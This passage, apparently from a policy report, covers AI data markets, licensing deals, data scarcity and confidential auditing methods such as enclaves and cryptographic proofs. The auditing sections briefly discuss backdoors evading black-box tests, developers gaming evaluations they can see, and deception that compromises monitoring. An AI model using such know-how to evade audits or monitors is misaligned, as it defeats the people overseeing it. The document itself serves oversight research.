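With *p* = 0.5 and *C* = $1 million, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth up to $1 million, while a scheme that takes three colluding providers to break can protect one worth up to $21 million. If the secret is worth more than the limit, the seller can still reveal part of it. But the calculation treats the chances of detection as independent, and if all the providers use the same chip, one flaw could expose every part of the secret at once.

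The agents also have to judge value accurately. The buyer's budget limits how much its agent can overpay, and the seller's agent can reject an offer that is too low. In an example where the seller receives 60% of the value, the buyer expects to gain until errors reach 0.6, on a scale where the most valuable idea is worth 1. Without a budget limit, the gains disappear at 0.4. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be larger for complex inventions. Some ideas are also hard to test in an enclave, where an agent could run a program or check a mathematical proof but couldn't repeat a two-year drug trial.

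Even a perfect enclave protects the idea only until the sale. The buyer then has a copy and could leak or resell it, so the seller still depends on a contract.

### Disclosure to a buyer and disclosure to the public

These sales can all work as intended without the public learning anything. A newspaper that licenses its archive for training discloses it to the developer, and an inventor who sells an idea through an enclave discloses it to one buyer.

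Licensing can also take information away from the public. Suppose a medical society posts thousands of annotated case reports online each year, and five developers train on them for free. When data become scarce, the society puts new reports behind a licence and sells access to the same five developers. The market for data grows, but so does secrecy, because students and independent researchers can no longer read the new reports that the developers still receive. The society's contracts will probably also require confidentiality, to prevent resale.

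Selling records that were always private, such as hospital scans that would never have been posted online, gives the developer data without reducing public access. A rise in licensing is therefore a sign of growing secrecy only if the sellers would otherwise have published the data.

Academics and journalists who rely on public material lose access when new data move from the open web into licensed collections. They can search a public web archive for test questions that a model might have memorised, but not a dataset that only the developer and its supplier hold. An auditor with access to the developer's records may be better off, because contracts can be used to establish what the developer bought and from whom, whereas text scraped from millions of websites can be hard to trace.

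The licence may also stop the auditor from seeing the data itself. If it forbids the developer to show the data to third parties, even a willing developer needs the seller's permission. A clause allowing confidential audits, perhaps inside an enclave, would remove that obstacle, and the seller need not lose any customers by agreeing to it.

Under a non-exclusive licence, overseers and alignment researchers could also buy access directly from the seller. An extra user costs the seller almost nothing, so it could charge them far less than it charges developers if it trusts them not to leak the data. An exclusive licence may rule this out and leave the developer to decide whether anyone else can use the data to check its model.

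## The case that secrets can be kept from rivals and still shown to auditors

A trade secret loses its value when competitors learn it, so a company can still show it to an auditor who keeps it confidential. Brundage and colleagues therefore see no basic conflict between commercial secrecy and oversight. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, prospective buyers and product-testing laboratories, and they hire specialists to break into their own computers and report the weaknesses.

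The law can also set different disclosure rules for different audiences. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* points out that competitors, the wider public and the people an automated system assesses have different uses for information about it. A company could publish separate rates for how often its hiring software wrongly rejects men and women without revealing much about how the software works. Under the article's proposal, a large gap between the two rates would create a legal presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the company would have to rebut to avoid disclosing more.

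### What auditors can learn at each level of access

How much an auditor needs to see depends on the question the audit is meant to answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access: black-box access, where auditors can only send queries and read the answers; white-box access to the model's inner workings; and "outside-the-box" access to the data, code and documents behind the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides these further and sets out the risks of each.

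An auditor who can only query a model can find out whether it will help with harmful tasks such as a cyberattack, and which prompts get around its refusals. The developer reveals little more to the auditor than to its customers. But nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so finding no problem is weak evidence that there is none. These black-box tests have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

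An auditor who gets a refusal also can't easily tell whether the model is unable to help or has only learned to refuse. A developer can settle this by providing a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse, and switching off the filters that screen prompts and answers. The auditor then sees what the model could do for someone who defeated its safeguards. The main risk at this level of access is misuse, because leaked transcripts could help criminals and a dishonest auditor could use the model for an attack.

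White-box access covers a model's weights and its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. Auditors can search these for signs of deception or hidden abilities that never show up in the model's answers. They can also train the model a little further on their own data, which may bring out abilities that prompting misses. But white-box access exposes a developer's most valuable secret, since anyone who copies the weights has the product. Even an evaluator with only partial access, who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting auditors run their analyses through an interface.

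Training data and documentation help explain where an ability came from. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model that drew a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing was impressive unless the training data already contained many like it, and people had posted TikZ animals online. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose as little as the topics and websites it excluded, or as much as its full method for selecting and generating data, along with a way for evaluators to query the datasets. The fuller disclosure exposes methods that competitors could copy. Data scarcity matters most at this level because it raises the value of the data and of methods for getting more out of it.

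Other questions are about the company itself, such as whether managers followed their own safety rules before a release. To answer them, auditors need to interview staff and read meeting notes, incident reports and records of computing use. These sources can also reveal unreleased products and business plans.

Deeper access always carries some commercial risk. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that, setting aside the resources required, each stronger form of access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system.

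### Auditors need secrets too

Most proposals for confidential auditing concentrate on protecting the developer. Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators need protection too. They describe a "mutual privacy problem", which arises when each side needs to know something the other wants to hide. For example, an evaluator may need to examine weights that the developer guards, while the developer wants to monitor the evaluator's work, which would reveal the test questions.

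A developer that sees an evaluator's questions can train its model on them. Even if it knows only how the evaluator will score the answers, it may be able to raise the score without making the model safer. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the cars recognised the official test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is happening and controls the system throughout.

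Evaluators commonly send their questions to servers run by the developer, which could record them. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no data, but it is unclear whether this promise covers evaluations or how an evaluator would verify it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore held back their fully private questions when they tested OpenAI's o3 model and used a "semi-private" set that would be less harmful to leak.

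Hiding the tests has drawbacks. Anthropic concluded after an early outside audit that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. *TRUCE* (2024), which proposes ways to keep tests private, acknowledges that flaws in a private test may go unnoticed and that other researchers will find the test harder to use.

### Contracts, inspections and enclaves

The simplest protection is a confidentiality agreement that makes auditors liable for leaks. But auditors who work for several developers will still remember what they learned from each, and may pass know-how from one to another without meaning to.

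To limit conflicts of interest, Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no direct shares in the company they examine, and people who move between developers and auditing firms to wait out a cooling-off period. They also want auditing firms to avoid depending on any one client. Rules in other fields often treat dependence as a concern once a client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Staying below that level could be hard with so few leading AI developers, since an auditor with five clients paying equal fees would get 20% from each.

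For material that should not leave the building, auditors can work on site. Combining safeguards that Brundage and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues take from other industries, an inspection might run as follows:

1. The two sides agree in writing what the auditors may examine, what they may take away and who settles disputes.
2. The developer provides a reading room, monitored computers and accounts that expire automatically.
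3. The auditors choose which records to sample, and the system logs every file they open.
4. A small "clean team" sees the most sensitive material and passes only its conclusions to the other auditors.
5. The developer corrects factual errors in the draft. The auditors publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends limiting how long auditors can access highly sensitive technical material and how many queries they can make. A few hundred queries may be enough to investigate a problem but too few to copy a model. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, worked under such a limit when OpenAI let it read the hidden reasoning of two models.

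A secure enclave, a protected area of hardware, can let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose that the developer load the model into the enclave and the auditor load the questions and the code that runs the test. The enclave runs the test, and the parties publish the results in a public registry with a cryptographic record of what ran. Users can then check that they are dealing with the model that passed.

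Such systems are still at an early stage. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one from OpenMined, a privacy-technology group, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Bucknall and colleagues note that a demonstration of the approach revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator and allowed only standard tests. Enclaves also suit fixed tests better than open-ended investigations, in which the evaluator chooses each question based on the previous answer.

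### Checking a training set without reading it

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 private test questions and wants to know how many were in a developer's training data. The auditor won't reveal the questions, and the developer won't reveal the data. They could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the items two lists have in common and reveals nothing else about what is on them, as *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (2025) explains. The check might go like this:

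1. Both sides cut their text into short passages by the same rule, so that a question can match even if it appears in the middle of a long web page.
2. They encrypt the passages, and the software compares them in encrypted form.
3. The auditor learns which questions match. The developer does not.
4. The auditor compares the model's score on the matching questions with its score on the rest.

Say 300 questions match, and the model gets 285 of them right, or 95%. It gets 420 of the other 700 right, or 60%. Its overall score is 70.5%, but 60% is a better estimate of how it handles questions it has not seen. The estimate is rough, because the matching questions may be well-known, easier ones. The method can also miss reworded or translated questions.

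A developer could cheat by leaving some of its training files out of the comparison. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer first publishes a commitment to its dataset, a kind of digital fingerprint that prevents it from changing the data later. After training, it proves that training on exactly those data produced the model, which it could not do if it had used a file outside the committed dataset. An auditor can then name a calculation, such as a search for certain text, and the developer runs it on the hidden data and proves that the answer is correct.

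Audits of this kind cost as little as $10 for a simple recommendation system and $108 for an image classifier. They reveal the model's architecture but not its weights. They don't protect against deliberately corrupted data, since a proof can show which data the developer used but not whether the data were sound. The developer also sees what the auditor is searching for, so any test questions would not stay secret.

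Language models are currently too large for this approach. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one step of training an image model. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also treats proofs of how a developer trained its model as a field only beginning to produce prototypes.

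Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by testing the finished model and ignoring the training process. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some passages, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. The order matters, because a developer that knew the passages in advance could adjust the model to suit them. The standard measure is the loss,

loss = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ),

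where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the next token before seeing it. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to each of ten tokens, the loss is about 1.1. At 0.2 each, it is about 16.1. An unusually low loss suggests that the model has memorised the passage, though common phrases are also easy to predict. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. This method also shows the passages to the developer, so an auditor can use each secret question only once.

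An auditor who only wants a fair test can more simply write new questions after the developer has finalized the model. The auditor then doesn't need to search the training data for the questions, but this test can't show whether the data included stolen or dangerous material.

### Precedents from regulation and computer security

Drug inspectors, tax authorities and antitrust officials already see companies' confidential information, and they know roughly what they are looking for. A drug inspector, for instance, checks a factory against written manufacturing requirements.

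AI regulators may need to see more of how a product is made than many other regulators do. A car regulator can test a finished car and draw on published engineering research without studying how the manufacturer designed it. Government and university laboratories can't afford to rebuild the largest AI models, and smaller public models behave differently. *An Economy of AI Agents* therefore argues that evaluating the largest models requires access to their data and training procedures. But governments don't yet have requirements for these models equivalent to the drug inspector's.

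Computer security offers a precedent for more openness than confidential access allows. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned how it worked. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, describe how the field came to accept this idea despite decades of resistance from companies, which argued that openness would expose their intellectual property and discourage innovation. Some threatened researchers who reported flaws. Many companies now pay for such reports, and researchers commonly give the company time to fix a flaw before they publish it. Greater openness does not appear to have done the industry serious harm.

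This is encouraging for AI, although the survival of the security industry doesn't prove that openness was harmless to individual firms. The comparison is weakest for training data. A security company can publish the design of a messaging system while keeping its users' messages private. In AI, the private data shape how the system behaves, so Hall and colleagues consider the untrained model insufficient for analysing the system. Removing names from the data may not make them safe to publish, since researchers have identified people in supposedly anonymous Netflix viewing histories. The security precedent therefore supports publishing an auditor's findings after a delay more than it supports publishing the training data.

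### Where confidential oversight can fail

An auditor may become too dependent on the company it examines. Bucknall and colleagues note that most AI evaluations are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse to take part. An auditor who criticises a developer harshly may not get the next contract, even if payment for the current one doesn't depend on the result. Accounting scandals at Enron and other companies led the United States to create a board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, and eventually want someone other than the developer to pay auditors.

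The contract may also give the developer a say over what the auditor publishes and when. The developer can then fix problems privately, but a customer reading the report can't tell a clean result from one with the worst findings removed. Brundage and colleagues propose that every report list what the auditors did not examine and why, including any refusal of access. They would also have auditors draw a negative conclusion if a company refused access without good reason.

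Even an honest auditor with full publishing rights may ask the wrong questions. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new tests, so they rely on existing ones. Sampling can also miss rare problems. If 20 of a company's 10,000 incident reports describe something serious, an auditor who reads 200 at random has only about a one-in-three chance of seeing any of them. Cryptography doesn't help with this, because a proof covers only what the auditor thought to check.

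Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance:

| Level | What the auditors do | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test one system over a few weeks, relying heavily on the company's statements | Intentional concealment and undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Gather direct evidence over several months | Sophisticated fraud and problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
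| 3 | Monitor all major training and deployment over several years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Assume the company may be trying to deceive them, and verify its hardware and records | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they judged that levels three and four were not yet feasible, though heavy investment might change that during 2027. Until they are feasible, confidential auditing works much better on careless or overconfident companies than on those determined to deceive.

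The public has to take most of these findings on trust, though an oversight board or a second auditor can repeat the work. Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators, but they find the case for public scrutiny compelling. As a compromise, they propose that evaluators keep tests secret in areas such as national security and be more open elsewhere. Accreditation would leave out academics and journalists without special access, and such outsiders have found many of the flaws in computer security.

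## Which human data are scarce, and whether their owners sell or withhold them

Developers will pay a premium for unpublished data only if public text and synthetic data cannot meet their needs. Public text has lasted longer than early forecasts suggested, and synthetic data is a good substitute for human data in mathematics and programming. Expert judgement and companies' private records are harder to replace. Some companies sell their records, while others have so far refused every offer to let developers train on them.

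### How much public text there is

The best-known estimate of when training text will run out comes from Epoch AI, a research group. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the stock of text on the public web with the amount that the largest language models train on. They first forecast that high-quality text would run out in 2026 (Fortune, 2024). In 2024 they moved the most likely date to 2028, partly because developers had learned to filter web pages better and to train on the same text several times.

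The revised estimate uses Google's index to represent the part of the web that search engines can find. The index held about 250 billion pages, each with about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At about 4 bytes per token, that comes to roughly 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in each number and arrived at a median of 510 trillion, with a plausible range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The range is wide largely because the number of pages is so uncertain. As a check, they estimated that the world's internet users have written 3,100 trillion tokens of text, an upper limit that includes pages search engines cannot reach.

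Adjusting this raw stock for quality and repetition gives an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens. Much of the web is junk, and experiments with filtering suggested that only 10% to 40% of the text is worth keeping after developers remove duplicates. But a model can learn more from a text by training on it more than once, which makes the remaining text worth three to five times its actual size.

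Training datasets grew 2.4-fold a year across about 80 language models released between 2010 and 2024, and the largest had reached about 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, the largest would reach 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years.

Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection from computing power. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the total is *C* = 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. Earlier research had found that developers get the most from their computing power with about 20 tokens per weight. Substituting *N* = *D*/20 gives

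*D* = √(20*C*/6).

A training run with four times the computing power needs only twice the data. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would need about 400 trillion tokens, the whole effective stock.

Villalobos and colleagues give the two projections equal weight and forecast that a single training run would use up the stock of text between 2026 and 2032. This would happen about a year sooner if developers trained smaller models on extra data to make them cheaper to run. The date depends much more on growth in demand than on the size of the web. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, doubling the stock would delay exhaustion by less than ten months.

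It is hard to tell how close the largest training runs are to this limit, because leading developers don't publish the sizes of their datasets. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues had to infer the size of GPT-4's dataset from the estimated computing power used to train it. The published dataset size for Olmo 3 is a poor guide to the size of the largest datasets, because its developer, the Allen Institute, has far less computing power than the leading companies.

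More recent writers still expect a limit. *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue's essay calling for an enormous data-collection effort, says there are about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text and that developers will soon have used them up. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* agrees that training data cannot keep growing exponentially, but argues that AI could still improve very quickly because better software lets developers get the same abilities from less data.

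### What can replace public text

Paying people to write more would be too expensive to help much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, an amount comparable to Common Crawl. Their wages would be hundreds of billions of dollars.

Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens of private messages, enough to postpone the exhaustion of training data by about a year and a half. But the messages are probably lower in quality than web pages, training on them would seriously breach privacy, and they are split among competing companies. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that existing pictures and video are equivalent to 300 trillion and 1,350 trillion text tokens respectively, which they consider too little to prevent a shortage.

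AI models can generate synthetic text in enormous quantities. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But when researchers repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier models, the results became more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces this problem, so synthetic data is better for supplementing human data than for replacing it.

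Synthetic data work best where something other than the model can judge the output. A chess program can learn from millions of games against itself because the rules determine who won. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for geometry problems, trained only on synthetic data. A developer can do the same for programming by having a model write thousands of solutions, running them and training on those that pass the tests.

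Developers now improve their models in large part by building reinforcement-learning environments, simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, call these environments central to training leading models. They cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments in the following year.

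Environments replace some human data but create demand for other kinds, since people still have to supply the tasks and ways to score them. As models improve, they stop learning from easy tasks. willdepue thinks developers are already running short of hard tasks, and that experts now write many of the tasks that are still useful.

Many kinds of work also lack a quick test. It may take years to learn whether a bank should have approved a loan, and even then a good decision can turn out badly. A drug may look promising in a simulation and fail in patients. A model can produce a million plausible loan files or experimental results, but checking which are right requires outcomes from real borrowers and patients.

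### The data that are still hard to get

Expert judgement is scarce because the supply of experts is limited and their time is expensive, but one expert can usually replace another. If a tax lawyer refuses to review a thousand model answers, the developer can hire a different one. The finished collection of reviews can become unique, though, if the developer that paid for it doesn't share it.

Records of real work are harder to commission. They include emails in which a team changed its mind, abandoned drafts, and traces of undocumented office routines. Employees produced them over many years while doing their jobs, and an outsider who paid actors to imitate the work would miss the unexpected problems. But many airlines and insurance companies have such records, and for some purposes one company's emails may be nearly as good as another's.

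Private scientific and industrial data, such as a chemical company's records of failed experiments, are the closest to unique. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) cites an estimate that AI models use less than 0.01% of the world's data. That figure overstates how much useful data remains, since much of the rest is probably duplicate files, machine logs and other material that would teach a model little. Still, even if only a small fraction is useful, it could be large compared with the public web.

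willdepue goes further and argues that today's models would be as good at accounting, law and many medical tasks as they are at programming if developers had equally good data for each. This is plausible but hard to verify, because programming also has an advantage in being easy to check. Better records might therefore narrow the gap without closing it.

### Websites that block crawlers

A website can ask AI crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt, and it can forbid scraping in its terms of service. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits AI training data, examined about 14,000 websites for its 2024 paper *Consent in Crisis*. In one year, from 2023 to 2024, new robots.txt rules restricted about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and about 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms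 of service restricted crawling for 45% of the collection.

These restrictions affect quality more than quantity. At the growth rate that Villalobos and colleagues estimated, losing 5% of the stock would bring exhaustion forward by about three weeks, and losing 45% by about eight months. But a developer that loses access to the best-maintained sites loses news and reference material that average web pages can't easily replace. The restrictions also mainly affect new writing, because archives keep many of the pages they copied before a site changed its rules. Common Crawl grew from over 250 billion pages in 2024 to over 300 billion in early 2026 despite the restrictions.

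A website that blocks crawlers is not keeping its pages secret, since anyone with a browser can still read them. A robots.txt file is only a request, which a crawler can ignore, although in the European Union it may count as the opt-out that copyright law allows. But blocking may cut off researchers. If a newspaper blocks Common Crawl to keep its articles away from AI companies, it also keeps them from academics who use that archive to study the web.

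A large site may block crawlers as a first step in negotiating payment. A developer has little reason to pay for text it can take freely, but more reason once the owner has objected and might sue. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for posts, most of which anyone can read.

### What developers pay

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compiled 24 major transactions from 2020 to 2025, using company announcements, financial filings and news reports. The following are some of the deals with reported prices:

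| Seller | Buyer | Material | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | News articles and archives | More than $250 million over five years |
| Reddit | Google | Users' posts | About $60 million a year |
| New York Times | Amazon | News, recipes and sports writing | $20–25 million a year |
| Tempus | Drug and AI companies | Anonymised patient and genetic data | $200 million over three years |
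| HarperCollins | Microsoft | Non-fiction books | $5,000 per title |
| Freepik | AI companies | About 200 million stock images | 2–4 cents per image |
| Video makers | AI companies | Unpublished footage | $1–4 per minute |

The largest content deals give a buyer access for a fixed period, and the seller keeps ownership. Sellers often price books, songs and pictures per item. Developers also pay to have existing data labelled, or commission new data from experts. Mercor, which recruits such experts, had annualised revenue of $450 million in September 2025. willdepue mentions a rumour that the figure has since reached about $2 billion, and estimates that AI developers spend roughly $7 billion a year with outside data suppliers. The essay's forecast of more than $100 billion a year by 2030 would require spending to rise about fourteenfold.

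Most of the licences are non-exclusive, so the seller can offer the same material to other developers. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas treat News Corp's agreement with OpenAI as an exception, and say that exclusivity costs more. The prevalence of non-exclusive licences gives some support to the view that scarcity leads to sharing, but their collection probably understates exclusive deals. Most data sales are private, and a developer that has bought something its rivals lack may not want to announce it.

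Buyers and sellers of data negotiate more than price. HarperCollins's licence limits how much text a model may reproduce word for word, and the academic publisher Wiley sold access for use in a controlled environment. News Corp accepted part of its payment in credits for OpenAI's services. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that such credits can tie a seller to the buyer, because replacing a model becomes expensive once a company has built its products around it.

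These deals show that developers now pay for the kind of material they used to take for free. They don't show how quickly prices are rising, because the collection doesn't track repeated sales of the same dataset. Most of the deals also don't make anything more secret. News Corp was already charging readers for many of its articles, and Reddit's posts stayed online.

Payments for unpublished video are the clearest case of buyers paying more for data that nobody else has. A creator who uploads the footage to a public site may lose the sale. But at $4 a minute, an hour of footage brings in only $240, which is probably too little to persuade a successful creator to hold back a film that could attract an audience. Creators are more likely to sell leftover footage than to stop posting their work publicly.

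The people who made the data often have no say in whether to sell it. Only 7 of the 24 transactions paid the original creators. News Corp's journalists, Reddit's users and Wiley's researchers were among those who received nothing. *Le Monde* was unusual in giving its journalists 25% of the revenue, which it did after union pressure. A platform may therefore sell its data while its contributors become less willing to post, as happened with many Unsplash photographers when their pictures went into a training dataset.

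### The sale of an airline's messages

In August 2026, Google won a bankruptcy auction for the internal data of Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier, with a bid of $10 million. Mercor bid $7.5 million, and ITPro reports that bidding started at around $5 million. Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) reports that the collection includes about 100 million emails and 500 million workplace chat messages from Microsoft Teams. Even if the whole bid is attributed to these emails and messages, it comes to less than two cents for each one.

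George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) lists about 30 million lines of code in the airline's sale, along with records of marketing, staffing and project management. The sale left out 97.5 million passenger profiles and about 50 million loyalty scheme records. A Google spokesperson said the data sold could help improve the company's products and AI models.

The auction let a developer use records that had been private, as supporters of data markets predict. It did not make them public, though the terms allow Google to sell access to others. The sale is also weak evidence of how a healthy airline would behave. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms hoard data because they fear losing their market to a competitor. A bankrupt airline no longer has a market to lose, and its creditors benefit from every additional dollar.

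The employees who wrote the messages had different interests. Hong (2026), in *‘Adding insult to injury’*, reports that flight attendants accused Google of gaining access to confidential information. Under the agreement, a court-appointed ombudsman oversees the removal of personal details before Google receives anything. Google also promised never to deliberately identify people in the data, and Ars Technica's *Flight attendants freaked out* (2026) adds that any later customers would supposedly have to accept the same terms. As with the Netflix viewing histories, removing names may not hide who people are, so the employees had some reason to worry. Workers elsewhere who learn of the sale may write less candidly, which would make future archives less useful to AI developers and to anyone investigating their employers.

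### Companies that refuse

Firms that are still in business have been more cautious. A major American financial services company, a large utility and a business software company each turned down requests for data because they feared helping to train a future competitor, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026). PYMNTS relies on reporting by the technology news site The Information, whose *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* describes similar wariness in several industries. The three companies are unnamed, and their refusals do not show how common refusal is.

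Biotechnology companies have reason to fear that sharing their data would help competitors. Anthropic, for example, has begun its own drug discovery efforts, including work on rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. A company that lets Anthropic train a model on its failed experiments might save a potential rival years of work. It might also help its existing rivals, since they can all pay to use the improved model.

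A company can refuse to supply training data and still work with AI developers. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes research partnerships with six organisations, including the drugmaker Bristol Myers Squibb. Jensen's *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* (2026) reports that Novo Nordisk, another drugmaker, plans to use Anthropic's Claude Science. In such arrangements, a company can get help with its own research without letting the developer train on the results.

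Developers have looked for sellers elsewhere. In December 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing licences for specialised data on subjects such as genomics. OpenAI's staff had spoken to Revvity, which makes diagnostic products, and to the accounting software company Xero. These talks show that the developers had something to offer and that some owners were willing to listen, though talks may not lead to sales.

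None of the refusals took information away from the public. A bank's lending decisions and fraud records were private before anyone wanted to train a model on them, and they stay private when the bank refuses to share them. The refusals are therefore weak evidence that scarcity makes knowledge more secret. Supporting that claim would require examples of people who used to publish and have stopped. The refusals are better evidence that owners of unique data have bargaining power, and that developers have not yet offered some of them enough money or protection.

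### The dispute over retained data

Companies also worry about what they reveal when they use a model. Many large customers want zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their prompts or the model's answers. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all conversations with its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, for 30 days. An adviser to businesses described an "almost allergic reaction" among customers (Forlini, 2026, *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*).

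Anthropic wanted the records to detect misuse. A thief with a stolen password can look like an ordinary employee, and the provider may not notice without examining a pattern of requests. OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train on their business customers' data, but some security specialists suspect that the companies can learn how customers work without training on the conversations. The chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir warned businesses in July that AI developers could absorb their knowledge. Both companies sell products that could benefit if businesses relied less on those developers.

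The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears* reports that Nvidia, Palantir and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton were among the customers that demanded new guarantees or reduced their use of the models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* describes firms that limit which models their employees may use and for which tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic both collect metadata, which is information about how customers use a service rather than what they write. OpenAI says it uses this to understand how people use its services. Anthropic says it combines and anonymises the data and doesn't train on them, but customers have little means of checking either company's claims.

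The developers soon offered better terms. In August OpenAI repeated that it would offer business customers zero data retention and announced a system that would let them store safety records themselves. In September Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) described a similar plan, which the company had developed with more than 100 customers. Customers would keep the records in cloud storage they control, and Anthropic's safeguards could still check for misuse. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with no data retention.

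Anthropic's plan to keep conversation records with the customer is a compromise between secrecy and monitoring. Deleting every conversation would protect the customer's secrets but leave little to investigate after an attack. Keeping the records preserves the evidence if the customer cooperates. The plan does not give outside auditors access, although they could in principle ask the customer for it.

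Companies that prefer not to rely on a provider's promises can download an open model and run it on their own computers, where the developer never sees the prompts. Forlini notes that this takes more technical skill and may mean giving up some abilities of the best commercial models. A firm might reasonably use an open model for its most sensitive research and a commercial one for everything else.

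A reader replying to willdepue's essay proposes a more ambitious solution, in which a model would learn on the job from a company's private data and keep what it learned there. The company would get a better model without disclosing anything to the developer. If this worked well, developers could sell specialised AI without first collecting every industry's records, and they would pay less for those records. Each company would also have its own altered model, and an auditor who had tested the original would not know how the altered versions behave.

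## How firms have chosen between patents and secrecy

Companies kept most of their inventions out of the patent system long before AI developers began paying for data. In surveys since the early 1980s, research managers in most industries have said they rely more on secrecy, or on getting to market first, than on patents. Economists have also studied a few cases in which a new law or a scientific discovery changed how well secrecy worked. Almost all of this research is about inventions rather than data.

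### Surveys of American manufacturers

In the early 1980s, Richard Levin and colleagues at Yale asked research managers at publicly traded manufacturers to rate different ways of profiting from an innovation on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). The answers covered 650 lines of business. Hall, Helmers and colleagues (2014) give the average scores in *The Choice between Formal and Informal Intellectual Property*. For new products, lead time (the head start from reaching the market first) scored 5.4, patents 4.3 and secrecy 3.6. For new production processes, lead time again scored highest, followed by secrecy at 4.3 and patents at 3.5.

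In 1994 a team at Carnegie Mellon University repeated the exercise with a more concrete question. They wrote to 3,240 research laboratories in American manufacturing and received 1,478 replies (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000, *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*). Each manager chose one of five percentage bands to estimate what share of the laboratory's recent innovations a given method had effectively protected. The researchers averaged the midpoints of the bands, so an answer of 10% to 40% counted as 25%. The averages exclude the smallest firms and cover 1,118 laboratories for products and 1,087 for processes.

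| Method of protection | Share of product innovations | Share of process innovations |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Manufacturing facilities and know-how | 46% | 43% |
| Sales and service | 43% | 31% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |
| Other legal methods | 21% | 15% |

The columns add up to far more than 100% because firms often protect one innovation in several ways. For example, a company may keep a product secret while developing it, then patent it and rely on its sales force once it is on the market.

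Secrecy worked for about half of both product and process innovations. It was clearly the most effective method for processes because the other methods, especially patents, worked less well there. A rival can buy a product and take it apart, but a process stays inside the factory. That also makes a process patent hard to enforce, since rivals can learn the process from the patent and the owner can't easily see whether they are using it. One chemical company researcher told Cohen and colleagues that if a process is "difficult to police, we'll take a second look before patenting".

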